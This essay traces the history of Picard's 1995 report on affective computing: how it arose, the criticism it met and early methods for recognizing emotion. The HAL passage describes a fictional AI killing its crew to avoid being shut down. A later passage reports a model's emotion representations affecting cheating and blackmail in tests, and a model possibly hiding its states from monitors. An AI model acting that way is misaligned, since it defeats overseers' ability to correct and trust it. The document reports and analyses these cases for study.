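# Rosalind Picard's 1995 report "Affective Computing" and the founding of the field

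## How the report came to be written, and why many colleagues dismissed it

Rosalind Picard wrote the technical report *Affective Computing* in 1995 as an engineer at the Media Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It is sixteen pages long and is number 321 in the series of the lab's Perceptual Computing Section. In it she named a new area of research, affective computing, which she defined as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". She argued that computers that deal with people need to recognize and express emotion, and she sketched how they might do so. No journal published the report, but affective computing has since become a research field with its own conference, society and journal.

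Affect is the general word for emotions, moods and related states, and Picard used it almost interchangeably with emotion. Many researchers place feelings on scales instead of sorting them into kinds such as fear or joy. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant and arousal from calm to excited, so rage is low in valence and high in arousal, while contentment is the reverse. Picard also distinguished emotional state, experience and expression, which people don't usually separate in everyday speech. A person's emotional state is the condition they are in, which nobody else can observe directly. Emotional experience is the part of that state they consciously perceive, and emotional expression is whatever they reveal of it, on purpose or not.

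The limbic system is a group of brain structures that lie mostly between the brain stem and the two halves of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Scientists do not fully agree on what belongs to it, but the usual list, as Picard gave it in her 1997 book, also titled *Affective Computing*, includes the hypothalamus, the hippocampus and the amygdala. She had been looking into memory and attention when she came to the limbic system, which she called the seat of memory, attention and emotion in the 1995 report.

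### Emotion and computing before 1995

By 1995, the idea that an intelligent machine might need something like emotion was almost thirty years old. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote in 1967 that a general theory of thinking and problem solving had to include the influence of emotion. Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher published a paper in 1981 on why robots will have emotions. In her 1997 book, Picard summarized one such argument, that a system with finite resources in a complex and unpredictable world has to look after several concerns at once, and emotions let it do so flexibly. Marvin Minsky asked in *The Society of Mind* (1985) whether machines could be intelligent without emotions.

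Picard seems to have come to the subject independently of Simon and of Sloman and Croucher, who are not among the 62 references in her 1995 report. Simon appears two years later, in the second paragraph of her book. She did cite Minsky in the report, but for a remark about how a facial expression affects the person who makes it. She also knew, from a 1988 overview by Rolf Pfeifer, of AI programs that imitated the mechanisms by which emotions arise. Those programs modelled what changes the computer's own emotional state. She wanted computers that could recognize people's emotions and show emotion to them, and she thought such models were often needlessly complicated for recognition.

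Manfred Clynes, an inventor and pianist, had tried to measure emotion through touch. His "sentograph" recorded slight changes in the strength and direction of a person's push against a fixed button. He reported distinct traces for anger, hate, grief, love, joy, sex and reverence, a list that mainstream emotion theorists would not have accepted. Picard took from him the term "sentic modulation", which means the way an emotional state alters voice, face, posture, touch and other bodily signals. Clynes told her that when he first presented his measurements to other scientists, they laughed him off the stage.

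Work on faces and voices was more conventional and further along. *Affective Image Content Analysis* (Zhao, Yao and colleagues, 2021) lists a patent filed in 1978 for a device to determine a speaker's emotion from speech, a 1990 paper on affect in synthesized speech, and the use of neural networks to recognize facial expressions in 1992. Picard's 1995 list overlaps with this one. Janet Cahn had shown which features of a synthetic voice to adjust to make it sound emotional. Iain Murray and John Arnott had reviewed the research on emotional speech and grouped the relevant features under voice quality, timing and pitch contour. For faces, the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen had published a coding system that engineers used to link measurable muscle movements to emotions. Two groups, one of them at the Media Lab, had programs that recognized several categories of expression. These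 people worked in different disciplines, but Picard proposed that their problems belonged to one subject and that the subject mattered to computing as a whole.

### From image retrieval to emotion

The fullest account of how she reached that view is her own memoir, *Affective Computing: From Laughter to IEEE* (2010), which she wrote for the first issue of the field's journal. In it, she warns that she is not a historian. She was also writing fifteen years after the events, when the launch of the journal had proved her right, so her account needs checking against what she wrote at the time.

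In the early 1990s Picard worked on content-based retrieval, getting computers to find pictures by what is in them. She had raised over a million dollars for her group's research. Working with scientists who study human vision, she and her colleagues built banks of filters that detected high-contrast edges and motion in ways that resembled stages of the visual cortex. None of this solved the recurring problem of how a system could find what interests a particular person. She had met a similar problem when designing computer architectures for signal processing, at AT&T Bell Laboratories and then at MIT. Engineers could specify a machine's priorities in advance, but the specification failed when something happened that it did not cover.

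The 1995 report supports Picard's account. It describes a tool that learned from a user's labels for images and then tried to label similar ones itself. A viewer might ask such a system to skip ahead to the dinosaurs. Picard wrote that finding rules for this was difficult, but that finding the most interesting part was much harder because interest involved affect and attention.

One Christmas Picard read *The Man Who Tasted Shapes*, a book by the neurologist Richard Cytowic about synesthesia, a condition in which one sense sets off another, so that a person may feel shapes in the palm while tasting soup. Cytowic argued that limbic structures below the cortex took part in this kind of perception. Picard had assumed that perception took place in the cortex. She began to read about the limbic structures and found that the literature discussed emotion throughout. Antonio Damasio's *Descartes'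 Error* (1994) then suggested to her that rational decisions depended on emotion as well. In the acknowledgments of the 1995 report she thanks Cytowic for opening her mind to the role of emotion in perception, so this part of the story also dates from at least 1995.

According to the memoir, Picard first looked for somebody else to take on the problem, "ideally male and established". She also invited Jerome Wiesner, a former president of MIT, to lunch and asked for his advice for junior faculty. He told her to take risks. She decided that image retrieval, though new, did not really count as a risk.

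### The draft and its dates

Picard wrote the first version over the holidays and part of January, when MIT has a break from regular classes, and quietly gave it to a few people in the lab. A student from another group read it and came to her door with six books on emotion that he said she should read. She read them, along with every other book on the subject she could get from the libraries of Harvard, MIT and the local network, and then revised the text.

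Picard gives no year for those holidays. The winter of 1994–95 fits best, since she dates her first talk on these ideas outside MIT to July 1995. Peter Hart, a well-known researcher in pattern recognition, hosted that talk at Ricoh Silicon Valley. In August 1995 she e-mailed the director of the Media Lab that her research group would now be called "Affective Computing". Both dates come from the memoir, but for the second she quotes the director's reply (he liked that people would confuse "affective" with "effective"), so she may have consulted the message as she wrote.

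Later writers date the report 26 November 1995, but the circulating version is undated. Picard cites a doctoral thesis from February 1995, so the January draft cannot be the final text. Her use of Damasio shows the same, if she read him after that draft, as the order of events in the memoir implies. She also lists as forthcoming a paper for a 1995 workshop and a book that MIT Press was due to publish that year, so she probably did most of the revision well before the end of November. The November date may only be when the lab issued or filed the report. By then she had already lectured on its contents and renamed her group after it.

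Picard misremembers some small details in her memoir. She quotes her 1995 definition of affective computing as computing that "deliberately influences emotion", but she didn't add the word "deliberately" until her 1997 book. She also writes that she first read about Clynes in 1991 and that Minsky introduced them "many years later", yet in 1995 she was already thanking Clynes for his comments on early drafts. These slips don't change the story, but they are reasons to treat the memoir's undated episodes as approximate.

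### The objections

Picard opened the 1995 report with the main obstacle, the belief among scientists that emotions were inherently non-scientific. They thought science depended on logic, testable hypotheses and repeatable experiments, and that people acting emotionally abandoned these. Her 1997 book quotes an introductory psychology text that described emotion as "a disorganized response, largely visceral". Nobody wanted such responses from the computers that ran telephone systems and nuclear power plants.

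Emotion was also hard to define and measure. Picard found more than a hundred definitions in the psychological literature and no agreement among them. Writers who believed in a small set of basic emotions had proposed anywhere from two to twenty. Almost everyone measured emotion with questionnaires, though they knew that people's reports of their own feelings were unreliable and sometimes wrong. Picard thought engineers could do better with sensors that people wore in daily life. When she proposed this to Jerome Kagan, a Harvard psychologist, he told her she was shooting for the moon.

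Picard also worried about the risk to herself. She was a woman in engineering with a tenure decision ahead, and she had worked hard to be seen as a serious researcher. She took "emotional" to mean irrational and did not want the word associated with her. This worry was documented well before her memoir. In *A HAL of a way to take the chip off Marvin's cold shoulder* (1998), a newspaper profile, Tony Durham remarked that the emotion most evident in the opening of her book was embarrassment at taking up such a soft and "feminine" subject. A few months earlier, as MIT News reported in *Picard lecture explores computers' affective potential*, she had welcomed the sceptics in her audience by saying that she had been one herself a few years before.

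Picard sent the revised text to a journal with a tradition of printing bold new ideas. The journal rejected it, and one reviewer suggested that the content would suit an in-flight magazine. The remark was unkind but understandable. The 1995 report contains no experiment, and Picard calls it an essay, argues largely through imagined scenarios, and quotes Spock and the rock singer Peter Frampton. She never resubmitted it, and she concedes in her memoir that the early ideas needed much more work to prove them before they could be published.

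"Affective Computing" circulated by hand and by fax. Picard gave a copy to Andrew Lippman, a talkative colleague at the Media Lab, who came to her doorway, jabbed at the document without a word and finally called it crazy. She asked whether crazy was a good thing at the Media Lab, and he agreed that it was. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*, received the report by fax, replied that he liked it and sent it on to the film's director, Stanley Kubrick. Nicholas Negroponte, the lab's founding director, had Picard co-write his *Wired* column on the subject. Some readers wrote in to say that a person at MIT could not know anything about emotion.

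The most common complaint among engineers was that emotion did not matter. After one of Picard's talks, Larry Rabiner told her that emotion was a very hard problem and that it "just doesn't matter", and asked why she was wasting time on it. She admired his work, and her 1995 report had cited an introduction he co-wrote to the statistical method she proposed for recognizing emotion. She answered that affect in speech seemed critical to how children learn language, since infants and even dogs respond to it. He listened, and she never heard from him again. She acknowledges that she may have explained herself badly. A famous computer scientist at MIT, whom she does not name, also told her that emotion was irrelevant. Other colleagues denied that feelings had any measurable physical component, a more useful objection because an experiment could answer it.

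Conference reviewers said Picard's early work on emotion fell outside their fields. She sent her first paper on recognizing emotion from physiological signals to the main IEEE conference on computer vision, and the reviewers replied that there was no computer vision in it. The Association for Computing Machinery turned down her first submission because it matched none of the listed themes in human-computer interaction. She suspected that the reviewers had stopped reading at the word "emotion". She may have been right about the ACM reviewers, but the computer vision reviewers had a point, since a paper about bodily signals is not obviously about vision. She got around the problem by putting phrases such as "signal processing" in her titles, and a signal processing conference accepted the papers.

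Nearly all of this account comes from Picard, and Rabiner, Lippman and the reviewers appear only as she remembers them. She has told the story consistently, although that does not independently confirm it. In Sigma Xi's *An Interview with Rosalind W. Picard* (2014), she again described the rejection by the vision conference, and the colleagues who said she used to work on respectable things and later asked her for data.

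### Peter Hart and the Media Lab

Fewer people supported Picard, but they were well placed. Hart, who was from outside MIT, had co-written a standard textbook on pattern classification that Picard cited in the 1995 report. While they were cycling in California one July, he urged her to drop the image-retrieval research she had just raised money for and work on affective computing instead. She took this as a sign that at least one respected technical researcher would not dismiss her.

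The Media Lab welcomed unconventional research. Negroponte liked to compare the lab to the Salon des Refusés, the Paris exhibition of paintings that the official jury had rejected. Seymour Papert, the mathematician and education theorist, told the faculty that while other researchers were improving the wagon, the Wright brothers had invented the aeroplane. Picard, whose maiden name is Wright, found this reassuring. The lab's corporate sponsors also paid into a common fund without conditions, and Picard writes that her group could never have started without it. The fund let her begin experiments before any review panel had accepted emotion as a suitable subject for engineering.

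## The report's case for emotion in computers, and the limits it set

Picard's 1995 report made two arguments for emotion in computers, and the engineers who told her that emotion did not matter were rejecting both. The first was that emotion takes part in perceiving and deciding, so a machine might need something like it to do these things well. The second was that people treat computers much as they treat one another, so computers ought to recognize and express emotion. The second argument does not depend on a theory of the brain and would hold even if the first were wrong.

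Near the start of the 1995 report, Picard said she was not proposing to build "emotional computers", and in the abstract she wrote only that affective computing "might" improve machines' decisions. She went further in her 1997 book, writing that computers that are to be truly effective at making decisions "will have to have emotions or emotion-like mechanisms" working alongside their rules.

### Synesthesia and perception

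Picard concluded from Cytowic's studies of people with synesthesia that the limbic system plays a central part in everyone's perception. Synesthesia heightens perception, and neurologists placed perception in the cortex, so Cytowic expected the cortex to work harder during an episode. But when he measured blood flow with xenon, he found that cortical metabolism fell sharply, while activity seemed to rise in the limbic system. Picard added that substantially more connections run from the limbic system to the cortex than in the other direction, which suggested to her that the limbic influence might be greater.

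This is a lot to conclude from one rare condition. The xenon method mainly measures blood flow near the brain's surface, so it could show reduced activity in the cortex more directly than increased activity in deeper structures. Later scans also count against the conclusion. In 2002 Julia Nunn and colleagues used functional MRI on people who see colours when they hear words, and found that spoken words activated a colour region of their visual cortex. Other laboratories have not always reproduced that result, but it is hard to reconcile with a general collapse in cortical activity.

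Even if Cytowic's measurements were right, they would not show that emotion was involved. Picard described the limbic system as the seat of memory and attention as well as emotion, and either memory or attention could explain extra activity there while a person tastes or listens.

Picard had better evidence by 1997. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux and his colleagues found that rats could learn to fear a tone paired with a foot shock even after their auditory cortex was removed. Damage to the parts of the thalamus and midbrain that process sound did stop the learning, and rats still needed the cortex for more complex sounds. LeDoux traced a direct path from these areas to the amygdala that is faster but less accurate than the path through the cortex. The fast path makes a person jump away from a large looming object, and the slow one lets them recognize a moment later that it was a beach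 ball.

She also cited experiments on mood in which people quickly wrote down words they heard. Happy people were more inclined to write "presents" than "presence", and sad people were more inclined to write "banned" than "band". These findings support the conclusion that emotion biases what people perceive, but they don't show that perception requires emotion. It also isn't obvious how a mood that biases spelling would help a machine recognize speech.

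### Patients who feel too little

The argument about decisions was the more important one for computing. Damasio's patients had damage to the frontal lobes, which communicate closely with the limbic system, and they felt less than other people. They scored normally or better on intelligence tests, yet they might keep putting money into a failing investment until they had none left, and they lost jobs, friends and families in much the same way. Picard described one of them, "Elliot", trying to choose an appointment time. He would endlessly weigh the merits of one time and then another, and he didn't seem embarrassed that someone was waiting.

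Damasio proposed that Elliot lacked "somatic markers", the good or bad feelings that healthy people come to attach to options. A bad feeling steers a person away from an option before they have reasoned about it, which leaves fewer options to consider. Picard connected this with a problem in logic. Any set of premises has infinitely many valid conclusions, and the psychologists Philip Johnson-Laird and Eldar Shafir had pointed out that logic cannot determine which of them are sensible to draw. The AI systems of the time seemed to her rather like Elliot, because they had large sets of expert rules but could not judge what mattered. She had already called belief in "pure reason" a "logical howler" in the 1995 report.

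### Sloman's objection

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher in the computer science school at the University of Birmingham, thought the argument from patients with frontal-lobe damage was a glaring mistake. In *Damasio's Error*, Sloman (2009) summarized it as claiming that intelligence requires emotion because damage to the frontal lobes impairs both. He gave the analogy of a car whose damaged battery silences the horn and stops the car from starting, even though the car does not need a working horn to start. The horn and the starter motor both draw on the battery, and either can fail while the other works. Similarly, two mental abilities can depend on a shared mechanism without either needing the other.

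Sloman had a candidate for the shared mechanism. In *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion* (2001), he divided the human mind into three layers that work at the same time. One reacts immediately, one reasons about hypothetical situations, and the third, which he called "meta-management", monitors and redirects the other two. A person who is infatuated or humiliated partly loses control of their attention, which can happen only to a creature that has some control of it. On this account, if frontal damage disables that control, the patient will lose both such emotions and the ability to manage a life, but the loss of emotion does not cause the loss of ability.

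Sloman compared emotions to "thrashing" in computers. An operating system that runs several programs at once can end up spending more time moving data in and out of memory than doing useful work. A fault that restricted it to one program would end the thrashing, but also most of the system's usefulness. That would not mean thrashing made the system useful, since adding memory reduces thrashing and improves performance. Sloman did not think all emotions were harmful, and he accepted that some, such as aggression in defence of a nest, have important biological roles. He also agreed that many problems are too large to search completely, but argued that a program can use rules of thumb to choose where to look without generating any emotion.

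In *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, Sloman (2004) argued that the word "emotion" was a further problem. If it covers every goal and preference, he wrote, the claim that intelligence needs emotion is empty, since everyone agrees that an agent with no preferences has no reason to choose anything. If it means states in which one process disrupts another, the claim is false, because such states often get in the way of sensible decisions. He complained that readers had missed this distinction in his 1981 paper with Croucher, which said only that intelligent robots would be liable to emotional states.

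Picard relied on the broad use in the 1995 report when she wrote that a surprising number of computer models implicitly include a limbic response. Her main example was backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks. Paul Werbos, who devised a version of it, said he had been trying to express mathematically Freud's idea that emotional energy flows backwards from an effect to its cause. If backpropagation counts as an emotion-like mechanism, ordinary neural networks already had one, and so did any chess program that scored positions to decide which moves to examine. Meeting Picard's demand that computers acquire such mechanisms would then require very little.

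Sloman was right about the inference from brain damage, but that does not settle the matter, because Damasio also proposed a mechanism, which his colleagues tested with a card game. Players drew from four decks, two of which paid large wins but lost money in the long run. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck and moved to the good ones, apparently before they could say why. Patients with frontal damage did not sweat beforehand and kept choosing badly. These results suggested that a feeling was guiding the decision. In 2004, however, Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned healthy players more closely and found that those who chose well could usually already say which decks were better. The sweating may therefore have accompanied this knowledge without guiding their choices, and the theory remains controversial.

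Sloman's other reply to Damasio was weaker. He thought it obvious from experience that people can settle a conflict between motives calmly, even coldly, by applying learned preferences or principles. But somatic markers may work without a person's awareness, so the absence of a felt emotion is poor evidence against them. Sloman argued more convincingly that bodily signals seem too crude to make up an emotion such as admiring someone's courage while envying their wealth.

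Sloman published his criticism in 1998, and again in 1999 when he reviewed Picard's 1997 book for *AI Magazine*. The review and her reply are therefore about the book, which made a stronger claim, rather than the 1995 report. Del Pin (2020) notes in *Resenha do livro Affective computing, de Rosalind Picard*, a later review of the book, that Sloman also found its definitions of emotion ambiguous. Sloman credited Picard with a "bold vision" that would inspire some readers and irritate others. Picard replied, as quoted by the Amsterdam art centre Mediamatic, that the review did not capture "the flavor of the book", though Sloman had raised interesting points and potential misunderstandings.

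That answer defends the book but doesn't make the inference from Damasio's patients valid. Sloman later complained that nobody had paid attention to the criticism, and that even people who had read it went on citing Damasio with approval. In 2003 Picard pointed out that her book had expressed "serious doubt" about machines that "have" feelings. Her position was thus more moderate than its critics might suppose, but whether machines can have feelings is a separate question from whether they need them to decide well.

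### The argument from social behaviour

Picard's other argument started from experiments by Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University, who repeated classic studies of how people treat one another but replaced one of the people with a computer. In one experiment, a person had a short lesson from a computer and then rated its teaching, either on the same machine or on a different one. People usually rate someone's performance more kindly to that person's face, and participants likewise gave the computer kinder ratings when they answered on the same machine. Picard noted that the findings held even for computer science students, who knew that the machine had no feelings. She suspected that the same habit of treating computers like people explained why users click repeatedly on something that doesn't work, as if the computer would notice their frustration.

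The participants were polite to ordinary computers that recognized nothing about them. The experiments therefore show that people bring social habits to a machine, but not that they want it to read their feelings or that doing so would make it more useful. Picard's case needed that last claim, and in 1995 she supported it with scenarios. In the main one, a computer teaching piano slows down and encourages a pupil who is making mistakes and growing frustrated. A pupil who looks distressed but plays every note correctly may be moved by a requiem or bothered by a stuck key.

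She also appealed to the Turing test, in which a judge converses in writing with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. The judge might describe a tragic accident, so Picard argued that no machine would pass unless it could perceive and express emotion. That is plausible, but a machine could recognize grief and reply suitably without grieving, so the argument leaves open whether it would need to have emotions. Sloman thought simple imitations of emotion were fine for games, for teaching, or for making software easier for inexperienced users, provided their makers did not mistake them for explanations of real emotion. He had himself made simulated robots that could be glum, surprised, neutral or happy, for students to experiment with.

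### The four cases

Picard sorted computers by whether they could perceive affect and whether they could express it. The examples in the upper row below are hers, and those in the lower row build on her piano teacher example.

| | Cannot express affect | Can express affect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cannot perceive affect** | Most computers of 1995, which she rated below a dog in this respect | A Macintosh whose disk icon smiles when the user inserts a disk |
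| **Can perceive affect** | A piano teacher that notices frustration and offers easier exercises | A piano teacher that also encourages the pupil in a warm voice |

Computers that could express emotion but not perceive it were the furthest along technically, since they needed only a suitable face or voice. Picard thought that computers that could perceive emotion but not express it might reassure people who disliked the idea of emotional machines. Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, can recognize emotions in others though his maker gave him none. Picard insisted that even a computer with both abilities would not have to be driven by emotion.

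She left two further possibilities out of the table. One was a computer that induces emotions in its user. She wrote that computers and all other media already did this, and that the open questions were how deliberately and for what purpose. The other was a computer that acts on its own emotions. The ethical and philosophical implications were beyond the scope of her essay, and none of her proposed applications relied on such machines.

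Picard explained in a footnote that she spoke of computers "having" emotions only as a description, as when a programmer labels the state of having received too much conflicting information "frustration". She doubted that electronic computers would ever have feelings, but she would have bet that they would one day be better than humans at faking them. In the main text she considered the view that computers with the power to kill should not have emotions. Computers on commercial airliners already had that power. If such machines were to have emotions, she thought they should at least face something like the psychological tests that pilots take.

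### HAL and the dilemma

A student asked Picard whether affective computing was better left unexplored. At the time she was thinking only of recognizing and inducing emotion, and she replied that the worst result would be malicious manipulation, which was already found in films, advertising and politics. Computers with emotions of their own worried her more. Her example was HAL, the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL speaks of feeling better and can see when a crewman is upset. It becomes afraid that the crew will disconnect it, and kills all but one of them.

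Picard thought a machine with emotion might turn on its makers, but that one without it might lack intelligence and creativity. Cytowic had written that the limbic system's ability to judge what is good or bad, and what deserves attention, makes a creature more flexible and intelligent, and that such a creature's behaviour is "unpredictable and even creative". Fixed rules could not safely replace emotion. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbid a robot to harm people, but someone can always devise a case in which the laws conflict, and a robot with nothing else to go on would be as helpless as Damasio's patients. Picard asked whether anyone could create computers that recognize and express affect, show humour and creativity, and never do harm by emotional actions. She left the question open and asked it again in a chapter for the book *HAL's Legacy*. MIT Technology Review's 1998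 review *Thinking About Emotional Machines* quoted the question from that chapter. In First Monday's *FM Interviews*, Picard also warned that computers can do harm by ignoring their users' feelings.

Both halves of the dilemma are weaker than they look. The claim that unemotional machines will lack intelligence depends on the argument from Damasio's patients, so Sloman's objection applies to it in full. His distinction between emotions and motives weakens the claim that emotion makes machines dangerous. Leaving emotion out would not have made HAL safe. HAL has a mission, and disconnection would end its part in it, so a computer with the same goal and no capacity for fear would have the same reason to stop the crew. In the novel, as Picard noted, the killings come from a conflict between telling the truth and concealing it. A machine without emotions could face that conflict simply because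 its instructions were inconsistent.

### Making internal states visible

Picard's safeguard came from crude videophone experiments at Bell Labs in the mid-1980s, in which she and her colleagues found that they wanted to see both the other person and the image that person was getting of them. She proposed that a machine that reads users' emotions should likewise display what it has read, so that they can correct it or learn why people keep misunderstanding their expressions. If computer scientists gave machines internal emotional states, people should be able to observe those too, and the computer "should not be able to hide its feelings from us". In *2001*, the crew would then have seen HAL's fear as soon as it learned of their plan.

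Picard's rule is easiest to follow for machines that have emotions only in her descriptive sense, where the "emotions" matter least. If a programmer has written a variable called "frustration", the computer can show its value on the screen. Sloman called such models shallow, because a variable named after an emotion may have little else in common with one. On his account, real emotions arise from the interaction of many processes, so no single quantity need correspond to fear. He also warned that watching a machine's behaviour can never establish how it works inside, and that working this out from its physical structure is just as hard.

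Large language models are a harder case because nobody writes an emotion variable into them. Whatever they represent about emotion forms as they train on text. In 2026 Anthropic's interpretability researchers reported finding internal representations of emotion concepts in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Strengthening or weakening some of these changed how often the model cheated or used blackmail in tests. An observer can thus measure something inside such a model that resembles an emotional state and affects what the model does.

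That partly achieves what Picard wanted. The researchers did not claim that the model feels anything, but her safeguard does not require it to, since HAL's crew needed to know what HAL was about to do. The larger difficulty is that an observer sees only the representations someone has already identified, and a model might be in some other state that leads to harm and has no human name. A model could also conceal a state in what it writes even after people have found the representation of it, so the second half of Picard's rule, that the computer be unable to hide its feelings, depends on people continuing to examine the model's internal representations.

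## How the report proposed to recognize emotion, and the first tests

A computer has to detect a pupil's frustration before it can respond to it. Picard conceded in the 1995 report that a computer cannot do this directly, because "no one can read your mind (yet)". It can measure a person's emotional expression and infer the hidden emotional state from that. She used "recognizing emotions" to mean only this kind of inference, which yields a probability and can be wrong. The computer does not measure the person's conscious experience, but that experience matters for checking the inference, since often only the person can say what they felt.

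Picard expected emotions to be much easier to recognize than thoughts. The number of possible thoughts is limitless, whereas psychologists had proposed short lists of emotions, and programs usually classify more accurately when there are fewer categories.

### The signals

Picard doubted that anyone with a good poker face could also keep up a "poker body", since someone might keep the nervousness out of their voice and still have a clammy hand. Even the face seemed hard to control completely. The nineteenth-century neurologist Guillaume Duchenne had claimed that a muscle below the eye contracts only in a genuine smile. Patients with paralysis on one side, who can manage only half a smile on request, may smile with the whole mouth at a joke, so deliberate and emotional smiles appear to use separate nerve paths. But later experiments found that many people can contract Duchenne's muscle on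 purpose, which makes it a poorer test of sincerity than Picard supposed.

Heart rate, blood pressure, breathing, pupil size, skin temperature and skin conductance, which rises with sweating, also change with emotion. All of them change for other reasons too, and Picard noted that exercise raises the heart rate. The psychologist Richard Lazarus claimed that every sign of emotion also has other causes, but Picard called this unproven in a footnote. A version of his claim later became the main objection to emotion recognition.

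The least familiar of Picard's signals was finger pressure, which Clynes measured with a device called the sentograph. Kirsch (1999) describes his procedure in *The Sentic Experiment*. A person sat in a prescribed position with one finger on the sentograph's button. At a tone, they imagined or remembered feeling an emotion such as grief and tried to express it by pushing the button. Anger and hate produced larger horizontal deflections than love and joy, which fits the idea that people push bad things away and pull good things closer. Clynes believed that each emotion has its own shape in time, which he called its "essentic form", and that a smile or a tone of voice can carry the same shape as a finger press. According to Picard, he had measured thousands of people and obtained comparable shapes from the foot and from the chin of a paralysed patient.

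Other laboratories have done little to confirm this. *Music Lessons for the Study of Affect* counts only a handful of independent replications, with mixed results. In the late 1980s, Hama and Matsuyama at Doshisha University in Japan had nine women press a sentograph in response to drawings of angry, joyful, sad and neutral faces (*Analysis of emotions based on the finger pressure pattern*). At first they did not tell the women that the experiment concerned emotion. The women still pressed longer for sadness and harder for anger. That is encouraging, but nine people is very few, and a hard press might only reflect high arousal.

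In a later phone experiment, *Recognition of Emotions Conveyed by Touch Through Force-Sensitive Screens* (2018), Heraz and Clynes reached 91% accuracy on eight emotions and a neutral state, but the result is less impressive than it looks. Clynes was testing his own theory, and the touches came from 15 volunteers whom the experimenters had selected for vivid imagination and emotional awareness. The volunteers had also studied descriptions of each emotion, including one in which people who hate "destroy, crush, and break", so the experimenters may have taught them some of the differences that the program then found.

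### One person at a time

Psychologists disagreed about whether each emotion produces the same bodily pattern in everyone, and there was evidence that it does not. Picard argued that an emotion recognizer needed only to find patterns that were consistent for one person in a context the computer could detect. She compared this to speech recognition, where programs in 1995 struggled with unfamiliar speakers but could learn one person's voice much more easily. Negroponte had pointed out years earlier that this was enough, since a computer that recognizes its owner's speech can translate it for other computers.

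Context mattered as much as the individual. A computer that could see its owner climbing stairs would not mistake a fast pulse for fear. Given that the owner had a lot of money in the stock market, it might also predict anxiety when prices fell. Picard imagined a computer that hears the winning lottery number, recognizes it as its owner's and predicts elation. The owner then walks in looking distraught, perhaps having lost the ticket, and the computer has to revise its prediction.

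She used the same argument to set aside the dispute over basic emotions. A system that learns from one person does not need categories that hold for everyone. Engineers were also used to categories with unclear boundaries, and anyone who preferred continuous scales could treat "joy" as a region of a space defined by valence and arousal. She thought computers should start with a few obvious emotions and leave the theory to psychologists.

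The comparison with speech is weaker than it looks because emotion labels are harder to check than transcripts, which anyone who knows the language can check. Picard acknowledged in 2003 that people usually know whether they have recognized a word correctly, while emotions can be hard even to describe. Somebody has to label the examples from which a personal system learns, and that often means relying on the self-reports that Picard distrusted. Speech recognition later succeeded with strangers' voices by training on recordings of enormous numbers of people, which was possible because the words could serve as a common standard.

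### A model with three hidden states

Picard's main example of a recognizer was a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that infers a sequence of unobservable states from a sequence of measurements. Her diagram has three states, interest (I), distress (D) and joy (J), and one kind of measurement, voice inflection. In the model, a person is in one state at each moment, and the next state depends only on the current one. The diagram contains no numbers, so those below are invented for illustration, but they are consistent with her guess that people move into joy more readily from interest than from distress.

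| State | Probability at the start | Next is I | Next is D | Next is J | Probability of raised pitch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Interest (I) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Distress (D) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Joy (J) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Suppose the computer detects flat pitch, then raised pitch twice. It scores a possible path through the states by multiplying the probabilities of the starting state, each transition and each observation. Interest throughout scores (0.5 × 0.5) × (0.6 × 0.5) × (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.0225. Interest followed by joy twice scores (0.5 × 0.5) × (0.2 × 0.9) × (0.6 × 0.9) = 0.0243.

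There are 27 possible paths, and longer recordings have vastly more. The Viterbi algorithm, which Picard suggested, avoids scoring them all by keeping only the best path into each state at each step:

| Path ends in | After flat | After flat, raised | After flat, raised, raised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Interest | 0.25 (I) | **0.075 (I, I)** | 0.0225 (I, I, I) |
| Distress | 0.24 (D) | 0.0288 (D, D) | 0.0035 (D, D, D) |
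| Joy | 0.02 (J) | 0.045 (I, J) | **0.0243 (I, J, J)** |

After two observations, the best path has the person still interested. After the third, the best path has them already joyful at the second moment. A change from interest to joy is improbable, and a single raised pitch is not enough evidence to outweigh that. But raised pitch is much more likely with joy than with interest, so a second raised pitch provides enough evidence for the change.

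The margin is narrow, and the best path accounts for only 19% of the total probability of these observations. If the computer adds up all the paths instead, interest remains slightly more probable than joy at the second moment, by 46% to 43%. A cautious system would report that the emotion is uncertain. A computer piano teacher that has to respond immediately also cannot wait for the next observation to correct its last guess.

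Picard suggested training separate models for home, work or time with the boss, since the states and their probabilities might differ. She also described an alternative that does not start from named emotions. A program would use eigenvectors to find the combinations of measurements that vary most, and a researcher would then check whether any of these "eigenmoods" resembled a mood or a familiar scale such as valence. However, the largest variation in a person's pulse and sweating may have nothing to do with mood.

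### The first experiments

Picard and her students Jennifer Healey and Elias Vyzas began with bodily signals from people who were deliberately expressing emotions. This was the easiest case because deliberate expression usually strengthens the signals. In *Digital Processing of Affective Signals* (1998), Healey and Picard measured skin conductance, blood volume pulse, breathing and the tension of a jaw muscle. They then looked for the combination of measurements that best separated one group of emotions from another, and tested it on examples they hadn't used to find it.

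They could distinguish anger from peaceful states 90 to 100% of the time and high from low arousal 80 to 88% of the time, but positive from negative valence only 50 to 82% of the time. Guessing between two equally common options would be right 50% of the time. Anger is easier to detect because people can clench their jaws on purpose. The weak result for valence was a more serious problem, because a computer that detects only arousal cannot tell a delighted pupil from a furious one.

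The group also tried to distinguish eight states, close to Clynes's list: no emotion, anger, hate, grief, platonic love, romantic love, joy and reverence. *Affective Pattern Classification* (Vyzas and Picard, 1998) reported about 49% accuracy, 3.9 times the 12.5% expected by chance. *Toward Machine Emotional Intelligence* (Picard, Vyzas and Healey, 2001) reported 81%. The researchers had recorded one person daily over several weeks with the same four kinds of sensor, and they improved accuracy with new features and methods that allowed for differences between days.

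Those differences were large enough that recordings of different emotions on the same day resembled one another more than recordings of the same emotion on different days. A program that searched this data for "eigenmoods" might well have grouped the recordings by day instead of by emotion. The result also complicates the argument for person-dependent recognition, because studying one person removes the differences between people but not that person's variation from day to day.

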